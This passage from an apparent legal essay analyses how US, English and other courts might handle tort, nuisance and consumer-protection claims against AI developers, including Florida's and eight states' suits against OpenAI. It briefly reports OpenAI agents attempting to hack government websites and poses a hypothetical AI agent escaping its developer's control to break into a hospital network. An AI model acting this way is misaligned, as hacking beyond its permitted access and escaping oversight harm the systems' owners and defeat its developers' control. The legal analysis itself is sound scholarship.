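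But many private losses don't necessarily amount to the loss of a public right. If 100 million people each lose $3 to fraud, as in the invented example, a traditional judge might see 100 million small private wrongs, because each person lost their own money. A pandemic fits public nuisance much better, since protecting people from contagious disease is among the oldest uses of nuisance law. Hacking is somewhere in between. One company's server is private property, but an attack on a hospital network or an election database endangers something everyone relies on.

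A private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from what the rest of the public suffers. If someone digs a trench across a road, a rider who falls in at night can sue, but neighbours who have to take a longer route can't. The rule protects defendants from many suits over the same nuisance. It also means that no individual can sue over a danger that threatens everyone equally, much as in federal court.

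There are two ways around the special-injury rule. Public officials don't need a special injury, because the right belongs to the public and they sue on its behalf. The nonprofits can instead sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which has its own standing test of lost money, and use nuisance only as the underlying law they accuse the companies of breaking. The companies will probably call this an evasion, because the special-injury rule would do little to limit suits in California if a private group could enforce nuisance law by spending a little money on a problem. But California voters added the statute's separate standing test in 2004, and its ban on "unlawful" practices is meant to enforce other laws.

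### Opioids, paint and control

The biggest recent disagreement about nuisance is whether it covers products. Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson, alleging that its misleading marketing of opioid painkillers had contributed to an epidemic of addiction. In 2019, a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards the state's response. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to one in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Its main reasons were that the harm came from individual use of the drugs and did not violate a public right, that the company had no control over the pills once it had sold them, and that a manufacturer might otherwise remain liable indefinitely. The majority also thought that opioid policy was a matter for the legislature.

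California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), ten cities and counties sued over lead paint in old houses. The state's Court of Appeal limited the case to houses built before 1951 but upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted the paint for indoor use decades earlier, either themselves or through predecessors. The companies had no control over the houses, but the court held that helping to create the hazard was enough. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2022, a federal judge applying California law found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling suspicious opioid prescriptions. Walgreens agreed to pay the city $230 million the following year.

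The lead paint decision also helps to explain why the nonprofits quote so many executives. The paint companies were liable because they had promoted a particular use while knowing that it was hazardous. Selling a product that turned out to be dangerous wouldn't have been enough. The nonprofits want to prove the same kind of knowledge, so they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's filing for a share offering, which warns about the possible scale of a catastrophe. But those are forecasts about AI in general, whereas the paint makers knew that a specific product, used as advertised, was poisoning children. A developer's internal finding that a particular model could help someone build a weapon would be much closer to what the paint makers knew.

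The control requirement, in states that have one, is easier to meet for AI than it was for opioids. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, restrict it or switch it off at any time, whereas Johnson & Johnson couldn't take back pills it had already sold. In the July incident, the agents were running inside OpenAI, and no customer had misused anything. The argument is weaker against a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the model and run it elsewhere. The developer loses almost all control once it publishes, which is a reason to bring the case early.

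### Florida's case

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states. Attorneys general can sue without showing personal harm. Their authority comes from the state's interest in its residents' welfare and from statutes that make them responsible for enforcing particular laws. Even in federal court, a state can sometimes sue over its residents' general health and wellbeing, an interest that no individual resident could rely on. Attorneys general rarely need that argument in state court. Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), three lawyers at the firm Troutman Pepper Locke, remind companies in *Compliance in the wild west* that using AI doesn't release them from longstanding state consumer law.

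Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court of Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) establishes his right to sue in one short paragraph, whereas the Hawaii court took several pages to explain why Hunt could not sue. Uthmeier's office is authorised to enforce the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and common law claims in the public interest, and it has decided that this case serves that interest.

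Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts in the case: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of the alleged harm has already happened. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected data from young children. Deception claims suit a case about diffuse harm because the state can point to what the company told everyone and doesn't have to trace each injury.

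OpenAI moved the case to federal court. A state isn't a citizen of any state, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the parties' citizenship and needed a question of federal law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that it pointed to Uthmeier's allegations of conduct that would also violate a federal law on children's online privacy. His office replied that it had mentioned the federal law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, and that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The judge sent the case back to state court in September, after the dispute had taken up much of the summer. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she found she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. She also found no complete preemption,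 which occurs when a federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County judge for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors off ChatGPT. He cites the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. He also points out that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed slowing down and, according to the motion, had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

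OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said after the filing that the company had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. He also said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending.

Pusateri has a point if only OpenAI pauses, because its rivals would catch up and the most dangerous work might move to a less careful developer. But that is also a reason for a court order that binds all the companies. Companies that slow down together by private agreement risk claims like the separate lawsuit that Bot Mutiny mentions, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order would give them a much better defence. Florida sued only OpenAI, so the order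 it wants wouldn't solve the problem, but an order in the nonprofits' case might.

The motion also goes well beyond the complaint. In June, Uthmeier sued over how OpenAI designed, marketed and sold ChatGPT to people in Florida. In September, he asked for control over models that OpenAI trains elsewhere and that nobody in Florida has used. The consumer statute allows orders against a company that is "likely to violate" it, but a judge may find it easier to apply the statute to false advertising or children's data than to the training of a new model.

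Florida precedent is also a problem for the nuisance count. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued to force gun makers to redesign their weapons and change how they sold them. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal, refusing to impose regulation "in the guise of injunctive relief". OpenAI will probably cite the case. Uthmeier could answer that OpenAI still runs ChatGPT, whereas gun makers don't control a gun after selling it, and that he represents the whole state rather than one county.

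### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, eight other states sued OpenAI, each in its own state. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The post also links the suits to a $16.7 billion settlement in a case that Colorado, New Jersey and Kentucky had brought against Facebook over social media addiction. A settlement creates no precedent, but this one shows how much pressure states can apply over harm spread across very many users.

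Besides financial penalties, the eight states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment after the states filed.

This condition would be hard to enforce. There is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about which values those are. If a judge demanded proof, the order could amount to a permanent ban, but if OpenAI's own assurance were enough, the order would change little. A more workable order would set requirements that an outsider can check. For example, it could require that an independent body test each model before the company uses it to train the next one, or that a person approve every such training run.

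If nine states sue one company in separate courts, the courts may also issue nine different rulings. A judge in Iowa and a judge in Florida could impose incompatible conditions on the same training run in California. OpenAI would have to obey the stricter conditions, or both sets, so the state with the most demanding judge would in effect set the rule for everyone. OpenAI can argue that no state should regulate conduct beyond its borders. The states can answer that OpenAI chose to sell its product in all of them.

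### Courts and policy

The objection that judges would be making safety policy is at least as strong in state courts as in federal ones, because state courts have fewer standing rules to keep such cases out. It persuaded judges in the Oklahoma and Florida decisions, and California courts sometimes decline to grant orders under the Unfair Competition Law when that would mean doing an agency's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), patients asked a court to enforce minimum nursing hours at a group of care homes. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that this was a job for the state's health department. AI developers can argue that deciding how capable a model may be, and which safeguards it needs, is more complicated than enforcing minimum nursing hours.

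The care home patients could turn to a department with inspectors and powers of its own, but California does not appear to have an agency that licenses frontier models. Congress hasn't filled the gap. Claims Journal notes that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation, and that states and private groups have turned to lawsuits instead. If judges defer to a regulator that doesn't exist, the decision is left to the developer. But legislators may have chosen not to regulate, and a judge can't easily tell whether they did or simply failed to decide.

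The remedy a plaintiff requests also matters. A court can readily order a company to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, because the law already forbids hacking and anyone can see whether it has happened. To freeze the development of more capable models, a judge would have to define "more capable", supervise several of the world's largest companies, and weigh lost medical discoveries against a disaster whose probability nobody can measure. The nonprofits and Florida would do better to ask first for the narrower kind of order, even though it would leave much of the danger they describe in place.

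Most attorneys general are elected, so they can answer the charge of making policy better than nonprofits can, but they also choose their cases with voters in mind. A case about a suicidal teenager is much easier to explain to voters than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, which may be why both Florida and the eight states attached their requests about future models to lawsuits about children. Attorneys general can also drop or settle a case whenever they like. If Florida gave up its request about new models in exchange for stronger parental controls, the people exposed to the larger risk would usually have no way to object.

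## Whether risk, fear or lost income counts as damage

A state court that agrees to hear a negligence claim still has to decide whether the plaintiff has suffered damage. Someone who has faced only a risk usually loses at this point, even against a company that admits it was careless. Some other torts don't require damage. For example, a landowner can recover a token sum from a trespasser who did no harm. The damage requirement in negligence is also separate from the injury in fact that federal courts require. In the invented example, a loss of $3 is an injury in fact, but most states wouldn't allow a negligence claim for it because it is purely financial.

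### When is someone worse off?

English judges have considered what counts as damage mostly in asbestos cases. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), the claimants had breathed in asbestos at work and developed pleural plaques, which are patches of thickened membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms or turn into a disease, but they show that the lungs contain fibres that can cause fatal cancers. Lord Hoffmann defined damage as "being worse off, physically or economically", and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously found that the plaques did not make the claimants worse off.

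Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques* notes that the risk of a future illness didn't count as damage either, nor did anxiety about that risk. The claimants also argued that the plaques, the risk and the anxiety together amounted to damage. The judges rejected this argument too, which according to the New Law Journal became known in court as the "aggregation theory". One claimant had developed clinical depression, which does count as damage, but he lost because his employer could not have foreseen that a reasonably resilient person would react that way.

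A bodily change without symptoms can still be damage if it limits what someone can do. In *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered the claims of three men who had become sensitive to platinum salts because their employer hadn't cleaned its factories properly. They had no symptoms and would have none if they avoided the salts, but they could no longer do their old jobs. Two were dismissed, and the third said his new role paid much less. The court held that they had suffered a personal injury because their bodies had lost some of their capacity for work. Lady Black compared them to coffee tasters whose sense of smell had become slightly worse.

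Legislatures can also change the definition of damage. A 2009 act of the Scottish Parliament made pleural plaques count as damage, so a shipyard worker who has them can claim in Glasgow but not in Newcastle.

Under any of these definitions, a chatbot user who develops a psychiatric illness has suffered damage, but someone who only worries that a model might help cause a pandemic has not.

### Fear and the cost of check-ups

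Michael Buckley had a much better claim than most people who have faced only a risk. He removed insulation from pipes for a railroad, and for about an hour each working day over three years he was often covered in asbestos dust. The railroad admitted negligence. One of his experts estimated that the exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of death, and another estimated 1% to 3%. Even 1% is 2,000 times the 1 in 200,000 added risk of injury that each American bears in the invented example.

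In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Buckley, a railroad worker, could recover nothing for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. It also refused, by seven votes to two, to award him a lump sum for extra medical check-ups. The case concerned a federal statute for such workers, but the majority relied heavily on state tort law, so its reasons apply more widely.

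One reason was that courts can't easily tell real fear from exaggerated fear. Buckley had kept smoking despite his doctors' warnings, and had stayed in the same job when he could have transferred. The majority also worried about the number of possible claims, since about 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Nobody could predict the total bill, and the money might run out before the people who later fell ill could claim it. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, while people with actual asbestos injuries had been settling with a group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average.

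These reasons are at least as strong for AI. A model that could help cause a pandemic puts everyone at risk. If each of 340 million Americans could claim $100 for worry, the developer would owe $34 billion before anyone fell ill.

California has a slightly more generous rule. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber* (1993), its Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who fears cancer must normally show that they will more likely than not develop it. The court relaxed this requirement when the defendant had acted with malice, which includes consciously disregarding a known danger. But the plaintiffs had drunk contaminated water, and nobody has comparable physical contact with an AI model.

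States disagree about whether people can recover the cost of check-ups, known as medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a town's landfill had polluted the wells of 339 New Jersey residents. The state's Supreme Court upheld an award of about $8.2 million for annual check-ups but refused to compensate the residents for the added risk itself, which they hadn't been able to quantify. It also recommended that future awards go into a court-supervised fund, so that the money paid only for actual tests. The majority in Buckley's case cited this recommendation as a reason to deny him a lump sum, and left open whether a more limited remedy might be allowed.

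West Virginia's highest court went further in *Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999), a case about waste from a light bulb factory. Under *Bower*, someone with no symptoms must prove that:

- they had significant exposure to a substance known to be hazardous
- the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the exposure
- the exposure increased their risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear
- the increased risk makes it reasonably necessary to have check-ups that they wouldn't otherwise need
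- tests exist that can detect the disease early.

The disease doesn't have to be treatable, although Massachusetts is stricter about this. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), long-term smokers asked for a programme of lung scans. The state's highest court let the claim go ahead, but required proof of at least some change in the smokers' cells and proof that early detection and treatment would make the disease significantly less dangerous.

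*The Medical Monitoring Tort* lists 14 states that allow medical monitoring claims without a physical injury, including California, Florida, Massachusetts and New Jersey. Colorado is also on the list, but its Court of Appeals rejected such a claim in October 2025, in a case about chemical emissions from a factory. According to the law firm Dechert (2025), the court held that merely absorbing a chemical isn't bodily harm and that the cost of monitoring isn't a separate economic injury. Dechert also cites recent decisions against these claims in Delaware and Pennsylvania. New Hampshire's Supreme Court rejected them in 2023 (Inside Class Actions, *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims*, 2023).

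Louisiana's legislature overturned a court decision that had allowed plaintiffs to recover medical monitoring costs, according to *Medical Monitoring* by the tort reform group ATRA, while Vermont's created a right to recover them in 2022. Courts have recently tended to rule against plaintiffs.

### Lost chances

Doctors are sometimes liable for reducing a patient's chance of recovery. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to detect a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man would have had a 37.5% chance of survival with proper care. Under the usual test, his family would have recovered nothing for his death, because he would probably have died anyway. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court instead treated the chance as something of value. The jury had put full damages for the death at $875,000, so the family received 37.5% of that, or $328,125. Under a Massachusetts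 jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, a reduced chance now "counts as a real injury".

English law does not treat a reduced chance of recovery as damage in itself. Malcolm Gregg's doctor told him that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. The delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance.

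Lady Hale, in the majority, replied with an example in which the damages for losing a leg are £100,000. If courts compensated only for lost chances, a patient whose doctor destroyed a 90% chance of saving the leg would receive £90,000, whereas under the existing rule they receive the full sum. If patients could choose between the two methods, those with good chances would claim for the leg, those with poor chances would claim for the lost chance, and negligent doctors would nearly always pay something. She also noted that the argument in its widest form would make companies liable for exposing people to asbestos or cigarette smoke before anyone was ill. Gregg was still alive, so the worst outcome hadn't happened.

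*Matsuyama* wouldn't help many people exposed to a danger from AI. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice and left open whether a patient can claim before suffering the final harm. A doctor takes on the care of a particular patient who is already ill, whereas an AI developer has no such relationship with the general public.

But the idea would improve developers' incentives. In the invented example, leaving out the $200 million precaution adds $500 million to the expected loss. If all of that fell on 340 million Americans, each would have lost a chance worth about $1.50. A developer that had to pay everyone $1.50 at release would owe about $500 million, so it would buy the precaution. It could also afford to pay that amount, whereas it couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

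But the court would need a reliable estimate of a probability that nobody can measure, and handling each claim would cost far more than $1.50. If the catastrophe happened, the court would also have to decide whether people already paid for the risk could sue again for the harm. This is Lady Hale's problem of combining the two methods, on a much larger scale.

### Is being put at risk a harm?

Philosophers of law disagree about whether a risk harms the people exposed to it if the injury never happens. Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that it does, because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risk as well as injury. One point in her favour is that most people would pay to get rid of a 5% chance of cancer, even though they would probably never have developed it. In the invented example, her view implies that the developer has slightly harmed everyone whom the catastrophe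 could have reached, even if it never occurs. That doesn't mean they should all be able to sue, since a harm can be too small to justify a lawsuit.

Stephen Perry had argued the opposite in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). He pointed out that a percentage risk usually describes how often something happens in a group. Buckley belonged to several groups with different rates of cancer, such as pipefitters and former smokers, and whether he would fall ill depended on facts about his own body that nobody knew. If he was never going to develop cancer, the dust didn't damage his health. On this view, even a reckless developer has harmed nobody by the risk alone if its model never causes a catastrophe. Lord Hoffmann reasoned similarly in *Gregg*, saying that every illness has a definite cause even if medicine can't identify it.

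Perry's argument is less convincing when the outcome is still open. Lord Hoffmann himself made an exception for human decisions, which the law treats as free. An asbestos fibre may already have determined whether Buckley would become ill, but an attack using an AI model depends on somebody deciding to carry it out. People exposed to that danger may therefore face a real chance of harm, rather than just uncertainty about an outcome that is already fixed. Still, if nobody attacks, it's hard to say what they have lost.

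John Oberdiek argues in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) that people exposed to a risk lose safe options. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker takes another route. This fits the platinum workers well, because they felt healthy but could no longer choose their old work. It also implies that people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk lose something even if the catastrophe never comes, since they can't move anywhere to avoid it. But every passing car also takes away a completely safe option, and a risk of 1 in 200,000 changes almost nobody's plans. Oberdiek's account therefore needs some way to separate risks that matter from those that don't.

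Of these views, Perry's is the closest to current negligence law. It doesn't count against regulation, however, since safety rules don't need a victim.

### Lost income

Losing income makes someone worse off, but courts seldom allow a negligence claim for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to their property.

In October 2015, gas began to leak from an underground storage site near Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles. The company that ran the site took four months to control the leak, and about 15,000 people moved out. Local businesses, including a taekwondo school and a day care centre, lost many of their customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that the businesses couldn't sue in negligence for the lost income, even if the company's carelessness had caused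 the leak.

The main difficulty was limiting who could claim. The businesses wanted to include everyone within five miles, but the court saw no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away. Suppliers and employees farther away had also lost money. If the boundary of the evacuation zone decided who could claim, the company would have a reason to keep the zone small. The court also cited earlier decisions about insurance. A shop can estimate its own income and insure it, but an insurer can't easily price a company's liability to everyone who might lose business after an accident.

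W. Bishop's *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) gives an economic argument for the rule. When one business loses customers, others often gain them, so the private loss can be much larger than the loss to society. For example, parents who left Porter Ranch probably paid for day care somewhere else. If the gas company had to compensate the businesses that lost customers but couldn't collect from those that gained them, it would pay more than the loss it caused to society.

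The rule has exceptions. A notary who makes a mistake in a will may have to compensate the person who should have inherited, because the work was meant to benefit that person. New Jersey's Supreme Court went much further in 1985, when it let an airline sue over a railroad fire that had closed its terminal for 12 hours, but other states have mostly refused to follow it. The California judges expressly left open how the rule should apply "in cyberspace", and mentioned *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue over a data breach that had caused them financial losses. They also suggested that the state legislature might be able to improve on the rule, as the advocacy group Public Justice emphasises in *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*.

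Workers who lose their jobs to AI have a weaker case than the Porter Ranch businesses. Courts in California, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. have refused to award lost wages even to employees whose workplaces closed because of an explosion or a flood. Those employees could blame an accident that somebody should have prevented. A company that replaces its translators with a model usually does so because the model works, and a developer isn't negligent merely because its product competes successfully with human labour. Claims for lower wages are even harder, since a worker would have to show what they would have earned without AI and which developer was responsible for the difference.

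Making it harder for people to tell what is true seldom supports a tort claim either. A reader who is slightly worse informed has no injury to body or property, and usually can't show a financial loss. Someone whom a model falsely accuses of a crime may have a defamation claim, but defamation law protects that person's reputation rather than the public's access to reliable information. A newspaper that loses readers to AI summaries has a financial loss, but its negligence claim would face the same obstacle as the taekwondo school's. Public nuisance deals with shared interests of this kind more directly, though a court would first have to accept that the public has a right to reliable information.

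### Checking systems after an AI agent breaks in

The closest AI equivalent of medical monitoring is probably the cost of checking a computer system after an intrusion. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and gets into a hospital's network. Nothing seems to be missing, but the agent may have copied passwords or left a hidden program that would let someone back in. The hospital pays a security firm $300,000 to find out. No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer must reimburse this kind of cost, so the answer depends on analogy.

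The hospital would meet most of the *Bower* requirements if it could prove that the developer was careless. Its records would show the intrusion, the danger is serious and may stay hidden for months, and security firms have ways of looking for it. The Supreme Court's objections to Buckley's claim are also weaker here, because the hospital is claiming an invoiced expense rather than compensation for fear, and only those whose systems the agent entered could make such a claim.

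But medical monitoring claims concern disease, and courts may not extend them to computers when many states reject them even for people. The developer would argue that the $300,000 is purely economic loss. Data breach cases partly support both sides. In *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007), a federal appeals court applying Indiana law refused to award bank customers the cost of monitoring their credit after a hacker had stolen their details. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), another federal appeals court, applying Maine law, let shoppers claim the cost of replacement cards and identity theft insurance because thieves had already used some of the stolen card numbers.

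The hospital would have a stronger claim if the agent had altered or deleted files, since a judge might treat this as damage to property. In California, access alone might not be enough. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent Intel's staff thousands of emails criticizing the company. The state's Supreme Court held that this wasn't a trespass to Intel's computers because it hadn't damaged them or interfered with how they worked, even though staff had spent time dealing with the emails.

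Congress has already accepted that this type of cost is a loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims recover the cost of "conducting a damage assessment" if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and a developer whose agent escaped can argue that it didn't intend this. The act also excludes claims for negligent software design, which the hospital would most naturally bring. Amending the act to allow those claims for autonomous agents would be a fairly small change, and it would give the hospital a much clearer route to recovery than an argument borrowed from cases about asbestos and polluted wells.

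A business would probably lose in any state if it paid for a check after reading about the incident but the agent had never entered it, because it had no exposure. The analogy helps even less with an engineered pandemic, because there is nothing in anyone's body for a doctor to look for until someone releases the pathogen.

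## Causation, misuse by others and claims by many people

Someone who has suffered damage that courts recognise must still show that the developer's carelessness caused it. They must prove but-for causation to the civil standard of more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. When the same kind of injury also happens without AI, this standard can let a developer pay nothing for the harm it caused, or make it pay for about twice that harm.

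### Twenty victims in 120

Suppose that 100 people a year in one city would develop a psychiatric illness anyway, and a carelessly designed chatbot causes 20 more cases. If nothing distinguishes the 20 from the 100, each of the 120 has a 20 in 120 chance, or 17%, of having fallen ill because of the chatbot. Because that is below 50%, all 120 would lose in court, and the developer would pay for none of the illnesses the chatbot caused. If the chatbot had caused 101 cases, the chance would be 101 in 201, slightly over 50%. All 201 could then win, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

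Some scholars prefer proportional liability, under which each victim recovers a share of their loss equal to that probability. The table compares the two rules, counting one full award as one case.

| Cases added to the usual 100 | Chance that AI caused a given case | Cases paid for under the usual rule | Cases paid for under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 0 | 20 |
| 99 | 49.7% | 0 | 99 |
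| 101 | 50.2% | 201 | 101 |

Judges use this arithmetic. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the Ninth Circuit wanted statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

David Rosenberg argued for proportional liability in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). In the table's first row, the developer would pay for exactly as much harm as it caused, which gives it the right incentive. But its 20 real victims would each receive a sixth of their loss, and 100 other people would receive money for illnesses it didn't cause. That's hard to defend if tort law is meant to make wrongdoers repair the harm they did to particular people, but much easier if it's meant to deter. American courts have mostly kept the usual rule outside medical cases such as *Matsuyama*.

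The 50% threshold could also defeat the victims' claim in the invented example. The missing precaution would have halved the chance of catastrophe, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe happens, there is exactly a 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented it, and the victims need more than 50%. On the statistics alone, a developer that was careless under Hand's formula could escape a $10 trillion claim, but it would owe the full amount if the precaution would have cut the risk by 51%. Evidence about the event itself would normally move the probability above or below 50%. For example, records might show that the attacker got past the check that the precaution would have strengthened.

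Most chatbot suits don't depend on statistics, because there are records of the conversations. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself, and OpenAI relies on the same chat history in its defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. A jury can weigh such evidence about one boy, but a claim that chatbots made a whole population slightly more anxious would have to rely on statistics, because no transcript can show the cause of a change that widespread.

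### When courts have relaxed the test

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards their companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, and the chance was 50% for each. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. This rule mainly requires that everyone who might have caused the injury was careless and that the plaintiff sues them all.

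Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and decades later Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made those pills. Over many cases, a company with 10% of the market should pay for roughly the harm its own pills caused. But this works only because the companies used the same formula, which made every pill equally dangerous.

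English judges made an exception for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The workers in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) had breathed in asbestos while working for several careless employers, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had started the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, and Lord Hoffmann explained that the exception applies only where the possible causes work in the same way. Parliament overturned the limit for mesothelioma within months, so each employer is again liable in full.

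These rules mostly deal with cases like that of the injured hunter, who knew that someone's carelessness had hurt him but not whose. The 120 patients don't know whether anyone's carelessness hurt them. *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) is closer to their situation. Enid Costello had breathed in asbestos both at a factory and in the ordinary air of her town, and the factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma by only 18%. The chance that it was responsible was therefore about 15%. The UK Supreme Court applied *Fairchild* anyway, so the employer had to pay in full.

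The patients might still lose in England, because psychiatric illness has many different causes. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby's blindness might have come from a doctor's mistake with oxygen or from any of several natural conditions, and the House of Lords insisted on the usual test for causation because the possible causes were so different.

### Several developers with similar models

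Suppose a fraudster used one of five chatbots, and nobody can find out which. *Summers* would help the victim only if all five developers had been careless, so it would not help if one of them had good safeguards.

Market share is a poor measure of responsibility for AI harm because models differ in their safeguards. A developer might have 60% of the users but such good safeguards that its model accounts for only 10% of the fraud. Under *Sindell*'s market-share rule, it would still pay for 60%, so its safeguards would save it very little. For similar reasons, New York's highest court refused in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) to divide liability for shootings among gun makers by market share, because guns aren't interchangeable and the makers' sales practices had not all contributed equally to the illegal market. *Sindell* would work better if several companies ran unmodified copies of the same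 published model. But then the developer would be known, and the only uncertainty would be which company had run the model.

*Barker* fits better because it divides liability according to the risk each defendant created. An independent laboratory could measure how often each model helps with a standard set of frauds, and a court could multiply that rate by the model's number of users. No court appears to have tried this for AI, and developers would dispute the tests. But each developer would pay less if it made its model less helpful for fraud, which isn't true under *Sindell*.

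A plaintiff would also need to get the developers into the same case. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a California federal judge has told a group of writers to pursue their copyright claims against six AI companies in separate lawsuits. The fraud victim has a better reason than the writers to sue the developers together, because in separate trials each developer could blame the others.

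### What climate suits suggest

Climate change lawsuits are the closest test of how courts treat harm that many parties contribute to. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake that is growing as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, because researchers had attributed about that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE. He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against someone who interferes with their property.

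In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted in principle Lliuya's argument that a large emitter like RWE could have to pay for precautions in proportion to its share of emissions, even though his house was on another continent and many other companies had contributed. But Lliuya lost, because the court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to damage it. Since the judges didn't consider this a concrete danger, they didn't have to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to it.

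A German court might tolerate less risk when the threat is death rather than minor flooding, but that 1% is still far above each American's risk in the invented example. AI claimants would also find it harder to calculate a company's share. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so emissions are a fair measure of responsibility. AI has no equivalent unit, for the same reason that market share doesn't work.

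In New Zealand, the Māori elder and climate campaigner Michael Smith sued seven companies, including the dairy group Fonterra, for public nuisance, negligence and a new tort of damaging the climate system. The Court of Appeal struck out all three claims. In *Smith v Fonterra* (2024), the Supreme Court reinstated them and sent the case back for trial, without finding any company liable. It reasoned that judges should hear the evidence before deciding whether the old rules on causation could develop to cover climate change. It also held that existing climate legislation had not displaced tort law, so Parliament could still end such claims with a clearer statute.

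*Smith* is more encouraging than *Lliuya* for someone bringing a new kind of AI claim, but Smith only had to show that his claims were arguable. Lliuya's claim reached the evidence stage and failed on the evidence.

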